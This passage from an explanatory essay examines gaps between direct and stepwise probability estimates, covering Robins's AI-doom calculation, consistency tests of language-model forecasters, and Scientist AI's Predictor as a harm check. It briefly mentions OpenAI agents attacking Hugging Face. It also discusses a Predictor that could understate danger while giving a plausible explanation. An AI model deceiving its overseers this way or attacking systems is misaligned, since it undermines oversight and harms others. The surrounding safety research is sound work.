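Together these changes raised the calculated risk from 30.6% to 42.2%. The first seems to date from a revision Robins made within two weeks of publishing the original post, since he listed 25% as unchanged in 2026. He lowered the next two because AI had kept improving and capable models had done things that their own output described as wrong. He became more hopeful about stopping a misaligned system because recent incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, had warned people and prompted officials and AI companies to act. Those warnings have not led to the worldwide ban that Bentham's Bulldog's fourth stage requires.

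The increase from 30.6% to 42.2% is far too small to explain the sixfold rise, most of which came from how Robins adjusted the result after combining the claims. In 2025 he thought the result was much too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried too. These factors multiply to 0.09, so, as a commenter on the post noted, the final answer could never exceed 9%, even if every claim on the list was certainly false. In 2026 he dropped the first and third factors and replaced the second with a weighted average, giving 40% weight to his own 42.2% and 60% to the superforecasters' 0.88%.

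| | Claims as of June 2025 | Claims as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.09 | 2.76% | 3.8% |
| Averaged with superforecasters | 12.8% | 17.42% |

The new adjustment multiplies the estimate by 4.6, and the new probabilities by 1.4. Robins says that the change of method accounts for most of the increase.

Neither adjustment has a firm basis. Robins called the 2025 multipliers Bayes factors but applied them to the probability. Bayes factors multiply the odds, which would have given 3.8% instead of 2.76%. In 2026 he took a weighted average of two probabilities. Averaging their log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9%, and he acknowledges that he could have done this. The superforecasters' 0.88% is also for a different event, AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

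His list includes a route that most chains of this kind leave out, in which superintelligence is safe but doom follows anyway. He gives an 80% chance that safe superintelligence would lead to peace, and his totals add up only if the other 20% counts as doom. That route contributes about 12 of the 30.6 percentage points in the first post. He also describes the 80% there as the chance of a utopian future, so some of those 12 points may be for futures that are disappointing but not catastrophic.

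Robins also recorded the direct estimate he held before writing the first post, which was between 1% and 5%. Compared with the 30.6% from his claims, this is a decomposition gap of between −2.1 and −3.8, one of the largest in any of these cases. The long list of claims had made doom look more likely to him, the opposite of what critics of multiplying stages predict. He closed the gap with discounts that brought the answer back to the middle of his original range, and he warned readers to be suspicious of that. The commenter guessed that he would have chosen different discounts if the list had given a different number. A month later, Robins moved from 3% to about 8% during a debate with Shapira on the podcast.

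## Chain-rule tests of language-model forecasters

Robins knew his direct estimate when he chose the discounts that brought his calculated total back to it. Researchers can more easily keep one answer from influencing the other with a language model, because they can ask each question in a new session, where the model has no access to its other answers. They can also ask thousands of questions and count how often the total calculated from the steps differs from the direct estimate.

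Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, whether it comes from an AI system or a person. Testing a model on past events is quicker, but its training data may include the outcomes. Once a system forecasts better than expert judges, they can't tell whether a surprising answer is an insight or a mistake.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for answers from a model that can't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure would be an error that someone who knows nothing about football could spot.

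### The first tests

The first test was on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela's evaluation usually stayed about the same, but in just under one position in a thousand it changed by more than a quarter of the full scale.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. One check used Bayes' rule, which says that P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(B) × P(A | B). Both products give the probability that A and B both happen, but they take the two steps in opposite orders. GPT-4 had a "strong" violation on 59% of these questions, against 11% when the researchers asked about an event and its opposite. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a mismatch of 4 percentage points as a strong violation of Bayes' rule and required 20 for the other check.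 But the older GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 69% of the Bayes' rule questions and 53% of the others, so GPT-4 improved far less on the check that involved multiplying.

Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations on opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 59% to 69%. With only 51 sets of questions, that rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign that reducing one kind of inconsistency had helped with the other.

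In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested language models for the patterns of error that Costello and Watts had found in people. They asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. As in people, the errors largely cancelled in rules with the same number of probabilities on each side, and grew as the difference between the two numbers increased. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

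Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models act as if they combine a sample of cases with a prior belief centred on 50%. This pulls the average estimate towards 50%, as misread episodes do in Costello and Watts's model. The study tested only rules that add and subtract probabilities, but if the explanation is right, a model should also tend to give improbable combinations of events a higher probability than its own estimates for the steps imply.

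### Linked questions and the chain rule

Paleka and colleagues built an automated test that includes the chain rule. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a larger set that a language model had written from news articles. Questions based on news reports tend to have the answer "yes", so they also had a model change details, for example turning a question about India's wheat harvest into one about Pakistan's. All the outcomes date from May to August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

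GPT-4o then combined these into sets of linked questions. It first scored possible combinations for relevance, because a forecaster might reasonably be asked about an election and economic growth together, but not about an election and the world deadlift record. In a separate request, it rejected sets whose questions did not fit together logically. Any faulty sets it missed would make a coherent forecaster look inconsistent.

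The researchers ran ten checks. The two most relevant here are COND, which compares the product of two stage probabilities with the direct estimate for both events together, and CONDCOND, which does the same for three. For CONDCOND, the forecaster answers four questions in separate sessions, one for each stage and a fourth directly about whether all three events will happen. Because the whole event is defined as all three happening, it can't happen any other way, and there are no other probabilities to add.

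### What a trader could win

Suppose a forecaster gives the three stages 60%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to 12%, but says 20% when asked about all three together. The decomposition gap is 0.6 in log-odds. Paleka and colleagues score this inconsistency by calculating how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the four answers.

If the forecaster's prices never moved, the trader could win any amount by betting more. The researchers therefore use a market in which each bet moves the price. Moving an event's probability from p to p′ earns the trader ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The trader chooses new probabilities that are consistent with one another and maximize its worst-case earnings.

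In the example, the best choice is to move the stages to about 62%, 53% and 47%, and the direct estimate to 15.6%, which is their product. The trader then wins about 1.2 cents whatever happens. With m for the product and d for the direct estimate, the guaranteed profit is

profit = −2 ln( √(m × d) + √((1 − m) × (1 − d)) )

Paleka and colleagues derive this for two stages. It holds for any number of stages because a series of bets on them can reproduce a single bet on the whole event at price m. Here the two square roots are 0.155 and 0.839, so the profit is 0.012.

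A set of answers fails if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly what a trader could win from someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The example therefore narrowly fails.

Small probabilities pass this threshold easily, even when they differ by a large factor. The superforecasters' median answers from May 2023 gave a direct estimate of 1% and a product of 0.2%. This pair would allow a profit of only 0.003, so it would pass easily despite a gap of 1.6 in log-odds. The direct estimate would have to reach about 2.1%, roughly ten times the product, before the pair failed. Two answers below 0.99% always pass, even if one is 0.9% and the other is one in a billion. The threshold may be acceptable for questions about harvests and elections, but it would miss most of the disagreements that matter in estimates of extinction.

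The researchers also used a *frequentist* metric, which allows for random error. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster's answers would not match perfectly, so a set fails only if its mismatch is larger than this kind of sampling error would produce 99% of the time. For stages a, b and c and a direct estimate d, the score is

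|abc − d| / √( abc × [bc(1 − a) + ac(1 − b) + ab(1 − c)] + d(1 − d) + 0.001 )

and the limit is 0.129. The example scores 0.18 and fails this test too.

### Which checks tracked accuracy

The tests covered eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Most forecast both with and without instructions to reason first. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' average inconsistency, measured by the trader's profit, and their Brier scores, which are higher when errors are larger. The last two columns show how often o1-mini failed each check.

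| Check | Rule | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, market | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| PARAPHRASE | Two wordings get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| CONSEQUENCE | An event is no more likely than anything it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
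| ANDOR | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| AND | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| OR | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| BUT | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| COND | Two stages multiply to the whole | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| CONDCOND | Three stages multiply to the whole | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
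| EXPEVIDENCE | P(A) equals the total over "B" and "not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |

COND and CONDCOND tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions. With the frequentist metric, their correlations were still high, at 0.69 to 0.87, although BUT did better on the news questions, at 0.77. COND and CONDCOND may track accuracy well partly because the chain rule is hard to satisfy by accident. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes NEGATION, PARAPHRASE and EXPEVIDENCE. The same forecaster fails CONDCOND, because three stages at 50% multiply to 12.5%.

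The correlations come from at most fourteen forecasters, since the researchers excluded any that did worse than always guessing 50%. With so few forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one from about 0.3 to 0.9. Many of the forecasters were also the same model with different instructions, so they were not independent. The researchers warn that the results may not hold for later systems.

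They also point out that better models may be better at both tasks. To check this, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, well below those for COND. The chain-rule checks may therefore measure something more specific than general ability, but fourteen forecasters are too few to be confident.

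On the market questions, o1-mini failed CONDCOND about half as often as NEGATION, but this doesn't mean chains were easier for it. Three events rarely all happen, so the product and the direct estimate both tend to be small, and small probabilities pass the check easily. By the frequentist metric, o1-mini failed CONDCOND 45% of the time on the market questions and 71% on the news questions.

Neither metric depends on which answer was higher. For example, a product of 12% and a direct estimate of 20% get the same profit score as a product of 20% and a direct estimate of 12%. The published scores therefore show that the models often broke the chain rule, but not whether their products were lower than their direct estimates, as critics of multiplying stages would predict.

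### Making the answers consistent

The trader's calculation also produces a consistent set of probabilities, so Paleka and colleagues used it to build a forecaster called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related ones, gets a language model's probability for each, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question. If it applied the CONDCOND rule to the earlier example, it would replace the direct estimate of 20% with 15.6%.

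One adjustment doesn't guarantee consistency, because each question gets its own set of related questions. If a model gives a question 50%, a rewording 60% and a rewording of that 70%, adjusting each of the first two answers against its own rewording gives about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated the process up to four times. Using all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few of the checks, with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

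| Checks used for the adjustment | Failures on those checks, before and after | CONDCOND failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% | 0.185 |
| NEGATION | 43% to 9% | 93% | 0.201 |
| PARAPHRASE | 27% to 3% | 84% | 0.175 |
| NEGATION and PARAPHRASE | 43% to 6% and 27% to 2% | 94% | 0.202 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 27% to 20% | 74% | 0.173 |

The adjustments improved results on the checks they used but did not reliably improve anything else. The NEGATION adjustment made the forecasts less accurate and chain-rule failures more common. The EXPEVIDENCE adjustment helped a little with both, though it did least for its own check.

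Among models that nobody had adjusted to pass consistency checks, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. But if a developer adjusts a model until it passes a known list of checks, passing them is no longer much evidence of its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second AI system to search for questions on which the first is likely to be inconsistent, so that developers can't adjust the model to a fixed list.

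Yuan and colleagues suggest that arithmetic repairs disappoint because a model may have based its answers to two related questions on different evidence, and one can't tell from the numbers alone which evidence is stronger. They argue that a repair should also use the reasoning behind each answer. The same problem arises when adjusting human forecasts to make them coherent.

### Questions that resolve in 2028

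Paleka and colleagues also released a benchmark of 3,000 question sets about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. When failure was measured by the trader's profit, GPT-4o, told to reason before answering, failed COND on 66% of the sets and CONDCOND on 65%, its two highest failure rates on the ten checks.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues later used the benchmark in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) to test whether training on forecasting questions makes a model more consistent. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles. The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was more accurate and better calibrated on new questions from May to August 2025. The trader's average profit across the ten checks fell by 15%. It fell by 75% on AND and by 15% on COND, rose by 46%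 on NEGATION, and hardly changed on CONDCOND (from 0.036 to 0.035).

The model had become a better forecaster, but its three-stage products did not match its direct answers noticeably better than before. Although this result comes from only one model, it is evidence against using CONDCOND to measure a forecaster's progress. A check can distinguish strong models from weak ones without detecting improvement within a single model.

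### Betting tests on 2026 models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) applies the betting idea to newer models and different questions, and explains how to replace a list of separate checks with one complete test. A computer searches every combination of bets on a set of answers for the largest guaranteed profit. If no combination guarantees a profit, then by de Finetti's theorem the answers are coherent, and no other check of the same answers can find an inconsistency.

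Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar at stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. They also compared question sets of the same size and found that GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions were more tightly linked. That fits the high failure rates on chains, but they asked the models how likely two events were to happen together, never how likely one was given the other. The test therefore covers adding probabilities but not multiplying them across stages. Potash asked seven frontier models conditional questions about causes that the models had to infer.

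Training may succeed where adjusting the answers afterwards did not. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a model that was penalized during training for whatever a simulated trader could win by betting against it. Its median inconsistency on statements and their opposites was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after ordinary training, and it also answered more factual questions correctly. The training also scored its answers against the truth, which alone reduced the median to 0.118 and may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

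The same study found that larger models appeared coherent partly because their confidence was degenerate, like that of the imaginary forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150%.

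## Frontier models' direct answers against their own decompositions

Forecasting benchmarks can show that two of a model's answers conflict, but they rarely show what the right probability was, because each event either happens or doesn't. In October 2026, Potash avoided this by giving seven frontier models invented problems whose correct probabilities a computer can calculate exactly.

Each problem involves an event X and a *hidden state*, a fact that affects X and that the model must infer from the text. The model estimates the probability of X directly. It also estimates the probability of each possible hidden state, and the probability of X if that state is known to hold. A problem with two possible states takes five questions and one with three takes seven, each asked in a new session so that no answer can influence another. Potash then calculated the probability of X from the parts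 with the law of total probability and compared it with the direct estimate. The comparisons use 1,590 questions that every model answered.

### Four kinds of problem

The earlier example of the law of total probability, about the closure of a textile plant, comes from this study. Three sources have reported on the plant. Each source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The text gives the share of all sources that are careful (65%), the share of claims like the one about the plant that are true (30%), and the sources' track records. The hidden state is whether one of the three sources, a newspaper that says the plant will stay open, is careful. The evidence lowers the probability that the newspaper is careful from 65% to 25.8%.

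The other two sources disagree with each other. Together with the 30% base rate, their reports put the odds of closure at about 0.73 to 1. A careful newspaper is 85/15, or 5.7, times as likely to report that a plant will stay open when this is true as when it is false. If the newspaper is careful, its report therefore cuts the odds to 0.13, a probability of 11.4%. If it is careless, its report divides the odds by only 55/45, or 1.2, which leaves a probability of 37.4%. The total is

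0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model that got every part right but answered 40% when asked directly would have a decomposition gap of +0.41.

Each problem in another set describes a machine, such as a pump, and gives its inspection log. The hidden state is which of three faults the machine has, and X is a failure within 30 days.

The battery problems test causal reasoning. In one, a table covers 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept more than 80% of their capacity, but most of these came from the newer line, where slowly charged batteries did much better. The model has to estimate what percentage would have kept that much if technicians had charged all 500 slowly. The older line made 44.2% of the batteries, and 20.4% of its slowly charged ones kept that much. For the newer line, the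 figures are 55.8% and 78.1%. The answer is 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781, or 52.6%.

The remaining problems come closest to a chain of stages. Potash took claims from a public collection called HoVer, each combining several facts, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. One claim says that the publisher Ostrander & Pell has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes the author Corwin Ashby, and that Ashby writes about subjects such as the Cold War. The hidden state is whether the publisher publishes Ashby, which has a 48.7% chance of being true. If it does, the whole claim has a 93.9% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, the claim is false. The probability of the whole claim is therefore 0.487 × 0.939, or about 46%, which is the chain rule with two stages. Each claim also came with a second test, in which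 the hidden state was whether one of the sources was careful.

Every kind of problem except the battery tables had two versions. One gave all the numbers, so the task was a calculation. The other described them in words, such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". A model had to choose its own numbers for the verbal version, but its direct and rebuilt answers should still agree.

### Separating rewording noise from persistent incoherence

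Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", to tell rewording noise from persistent incoherence. Suppose the three wordings give gaps of −0.5, +0.1 and +0.4 for one problem, and +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6 for another. The first problem's gaps average zero, while the second's average +0.5, and a fourth wording of the second problem would probably give a similar gap.

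Three wordings are too few for the noise to cancel completely, so even a perfectly coherent model would have some averages above or below zero. The correction starts by treating each gap as the sum of a lasting part, which is the same for all three wordings, and a random part, which differs. The spread of the three gaps around their own average shows how large the random part is. If its variance is σ², the average of three gaps still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3. Potash squares each problem's average gap, takes the mean of these squares over all problems, and removes the noise:

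persistent incoherence = √( mean squared average gap − σ²/3 )

If the difference under the root is negative, the result counts as zero.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 show why the correction matters. Both have a mean absolute gap of 0.26, and their rewording noise is similar (0.50 and 0.53), but Gemini's persistent incoherence is 0.28, against 0.11 for GLM. These figures imply that averaging three wordings typically left a gap of about 0.40 for Gemini and 0.33 for GLM. Averaging thirty would cut the remaining noise to about a third, and the typical gap would fall to 0.15 for GLM but only to 0.29 for Gemini.

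An overseer can remove the persistent part by shifting every answer by a fixed amount only if the model errs in the same direction every time. Gemini's direct estimates were 0.11 below its rebuilt ones on average, but correcting for this would reduce its persistent incoherence only from 0.28 to 0.26, because the rest varies from problem to problem. The same was true of most of the models.

### How coherent the seven models were

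The table gives results for the hidden-state problems, without the battery tables. All figures except those in the last column are in log-odds. A positive direction means that direct estimates tend to be higher than rebuilt ones.

| Model | Mean size of gap | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Average direction | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
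| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

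The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models, differed from the probabilities implied by their own decompositions by less than 2 percentage points on average. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference was about 6 points. Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol have persistent incoherence with intervals that exclude zero, though GPT-6.1 Sol's level is much lower. The intervals are wide because this part of the study used only 57 problems, so the estimate of zero for Opus doesn't prove that it has no persistent incoherence.

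DeepSeek's persistent incoherence is larger than its mean gap because the two columns cover different sets of questions and squaring the gaps gives the largest ones more weight. DeepSeek's direct answers matched those implied by its own decompositions almost exactly on most problems and were consistently off on a few.

The size of the gap depended as much on the type of problem as on the model. When the text gave every number for the sources or the faulty machines, no model's mean gap exceeded 0.06. The next table shows the types of problem with larger gaps.

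| Model | Machine faults, in words | Sources, in words | Several-part claims, with numbers | Several-part claims, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
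| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Six of the seven models stayed at 0.11 or below on the verbal machine problems, so turning words into numbers was not the main difficulty. The gaps grew when the event was also a conjunction, meaning that several things all had to be true. Haiku's direct and rebuilt odds typically differed by a factor of about 2.2 (a gap of 0.80). Most scenarios for an AI catastrophe are conjunctions described in words, so this column is the most relevant to them.

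Potash's results also bear on the multiple-stage fallacy, because Potash recorded whether the direct answer or the one built from steps was higher. The profit scores that Paleka and colleagues used for their chain-rule tests don't show this. If models underestimate a conjunction when they estimate it by steps, the gap between the two answers should be positive. On the several-part claims, it was positive for Haiku (+0.22 when the text gave numbers) and DeepSeek (+0.19 when the text used words), but Gemini's was −0.32 when the text used words. Raising every product to correct for the fallacy would therefore have widened Gemini's gap, though half of these comparisons rebuilt the answer from a source's reliability instead of from the parts of the claim.

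Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek used about forty times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol and came third. Because different companies trained these models, Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wordings that led to more reasoning were no more coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13. These differences in reasoning length arose by chance, and Potash did not compare a model's coherence at different effort settings, which might have shown a larger effect.

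### Large gaps and large errors

An overseer who can't check an answer can still measure the gap. For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct estimate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A rank correlation is 1 if sorting the answers by gap and by error gives the same order, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large, depending on the model, when the gap was above 0.5 as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Grok's average error rose from 0.24 to 1.15.

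Part of the correlation between gap and error is arithmetic, since the gap can never exceed the two estimates' combined errors. If both estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37 even if the gap provided no other information. The study also pooled easy problems, where gaps and errors were both close to zero, with hard ones, so an overseer who already knew which questions were hard would learn less from the gap than the correlations suggest.

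A small gap is much weaker evidence of accuracy than a large gap is of error, because both estimates can be wrong in the same way. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean gap was about half of DeepSeek's, but its average error was nearly as large (0.34 against 0.37). On the verbal problems, the models' direct estimates, rebuilt estimates and estimates of the parts all had average errors of around 0.6 to 0.7.

Those errors come partly from how models interpret phrases about likelihood. Potash used phrases such as "usually" to stand for hidden numbers, and a model that assigns them different numbers will miss the official answer even if its reasoning is sound. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood. Neither asking for explanations nor using larger models reliably corrected this. A model that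 always assigns too high a probability to "unlikely" can still be coherent, so comparing its answers with one another won't reveal the problem.

### Which answer was closer to the truth

Across all the hidden-state problems, the rebuilt estimate was closer to the truth than the direct one only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing every direct estimate with the rebuilt one would have reduced average error by at most 0.07 for Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, and increased it for the other four models.

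The choice matters more when the two estimates are far apart. The table covers gaps above 0.5 and leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had only two and four such gaps, respectively.

| Model | Number of large gaps | Average error, direct | Average error, rebuilt | Rebuilt estimate closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
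| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

An overseer should lean towards the estimate rebuilt from the steps for Gemini, and towards the direct estimate for Haiku and DeepSeek. But the samples are small. If the two estimates were equally likely to be closer, a result as lopsided as Gemini's would still occur about a quarter of the time, and only Haiku's would be surprising.

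The parts also show where a rebuilt estimate goes wrong. DeepSeek's large gaps came mainly from its estimates of the hidden state, which had an average error of 1.06, compared with 0.63 for its estimates of X given the state. On one battery table, its parts were all correct but its direct answer was wrong. It gave 67.35% for the share of batteries that would last if technicians charged all of them slowly, when the right answer was 60.5%. The 67.35% was the share that lasted among the batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Someone who saw only the direct answers would have had no reason to suspect either error.

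Smaller systems differ even more. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that sort short texts into categories and give a probability for each. One task was to match customer requests to 150 possible purposes. The models did this both directly and in two steps, first judging ten broad subjects and then the purposes within each. Rebuilding the probabilities from the two steps cut Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. It also lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on two other sets of texts.

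One of Jev's errors came from how the categories were grouped. Jev recognised a request for help with an electricity bill as "pay bill" with a recorded probability of 100%. When Joy asked for the broad subject, Jev favoured "utility" and gave "banking" zero. Bill payments were grouped under banking, so the rebuilt probability of the right answer was also zero. Shuffling the list of 150 purposes changed Laya's direct answer 62% of the time, which suggests that shorter lists may have helped Laya, although Joy did not test this separately.

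A forecaster can also use the parts without multiplying them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write three to five informative sub-questions for each of 500 questions about real events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro was given the results before making its final forecast. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the questions. The extra research may explain some of the gain, especially since it was done two days later. The final forecast also can't be checked for coherence against the parts, because it is no longer independent of them.

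### Scientist AI

Potash chose the law of total probability because a proposed AI system would depend on it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, Scientist AI, which is built around a *Predictor* that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction from LawZero, the organisation behind the design, gives the example that the Predictor might respond with 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

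The Predictor can give a probability immediately or work it out in steps. In the stepwise method, a second component, the *Explainer*, suggests hidden statements that would help to explain the answer. The Predictor then judges how likely those statements are and how likely the answer is if they are true, and averages over the possibilities. For a mathematical conjecture, the hidden statement might be a sketch of a proof. Bengio and colleagues expect the immediate answers to be "potentially incoherent" and intend the stepwise method to improve them.

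Training would push the Predictor's direct answers and the answers computed from its decompositions toward agreement. The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating some initial beliefs on a fixed body of data, and the training penalty is zero only when every answer matches it. Since the posterior obeys the law of total probability, a perfectly trained Predictor would give the same answer either way. Penalizing inconsistency alone would be too weak, since a model could often avoid the penalty by answering 50% to everything.

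Agreement matters because the same Predictor would also act as a safety check. Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate the probability of a specified harm if it released the answer and if it withheld it. It would withhold the answer if releasing it raised the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. In LawZero's example, the question is whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the system refuses to answer if the Predictor gives a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm.

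Harder cases would be close to the threshold. Suppose the system refuses when releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm by more than 0.5, and the chance of harm is 1% if it withholds the answer. If the Predictor directly estimates a 2% chance of harm from releasing it, the rise is 0.70 and the system refuses. If the slower route gives 1.5%, the rise is 0.41 and the system answers. The two estimates differ by 0.29, about the size of Gemini's persistent incoherence. If the Predictor were off by the same amount for releasing and withholding, the error would cancel, but Potash found that persistent gaps mostly vary from question to question.

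Bengio and colleagues also expect consistency to make deception harder. If a Predictor understated a danger but gave a plausible explanation, the probabilities it assigned to the explanation would not support its conclusion, and training would penalise the mismatch. To avoid the penalty, it would have to distort many related answers in a coordinated way. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor by accident, as long as it never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. But they accept that a model could hold information it can't express in words, which this kind of check would miss. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor, and the direct answer and the decomposition would then agree on the wrong answer.

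The argument is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet trained a Predictor to test it. Potash's results come from ordinary language models, so they are little evidence of whether the training would work. They do show what a developer could expect when building a similar safety check from today's models. With GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, it would usually make little difference whether the developer asked for the probability directly or calculated it from the steps, at least on problems like these. That choice could change the check's decision with several of the other models, and repeating the question would not fix that.

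### Why catastrophe estimates may behave differently

Potash kept the true probabilities of the events and hidden states between 10% and 90%, because answers near 0% or 100% can easily agree. Many published estimates of AI catastrophe are below 10%, and the study provides little evidence about how coherent models are in that range. Treating answers below 1% as 1% also hides some disagreement. When Potash lowered that limit to 0.1%, the mean gap rose from 0.26 to 0.37 for Gemini, which answered exactly 0 or 1 most often, and hardly changed for the other models.

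The problems also supplied all the relevant facts. A model estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has to recall the evidence, select what matters and assess how reliable it is, and it may do this differently each time it answers. If it uses a past accident when estimating one stage but not when estimating the overall risk, the two estimates will rest on different evidence. That could make the gaps between its direct answers and its decompositions much larger than those in the study.

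Finally, the lists of hidden states were complete, since a source was either careful or careless and a machine had exactly one of three faults. But a list of stages towards a catastrophe may leave out other routes to it, so even a fully coherent model's direct answer could differ from the probability calculated from those stages.

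## Language models that fill in the steps of a cyber risk model

Potash's models worked on invented problems with known answers. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used a language model to estimate the steps of real dangers, for which the correct values are unknown. In December 2025 its researchers and their co-authors published two papers on cyberattacks by people who use AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of attack. Each result is a sum of money that depends on a product of stage probabilities.

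### From steps to yearly losses

Each risk model multiplies four factors:

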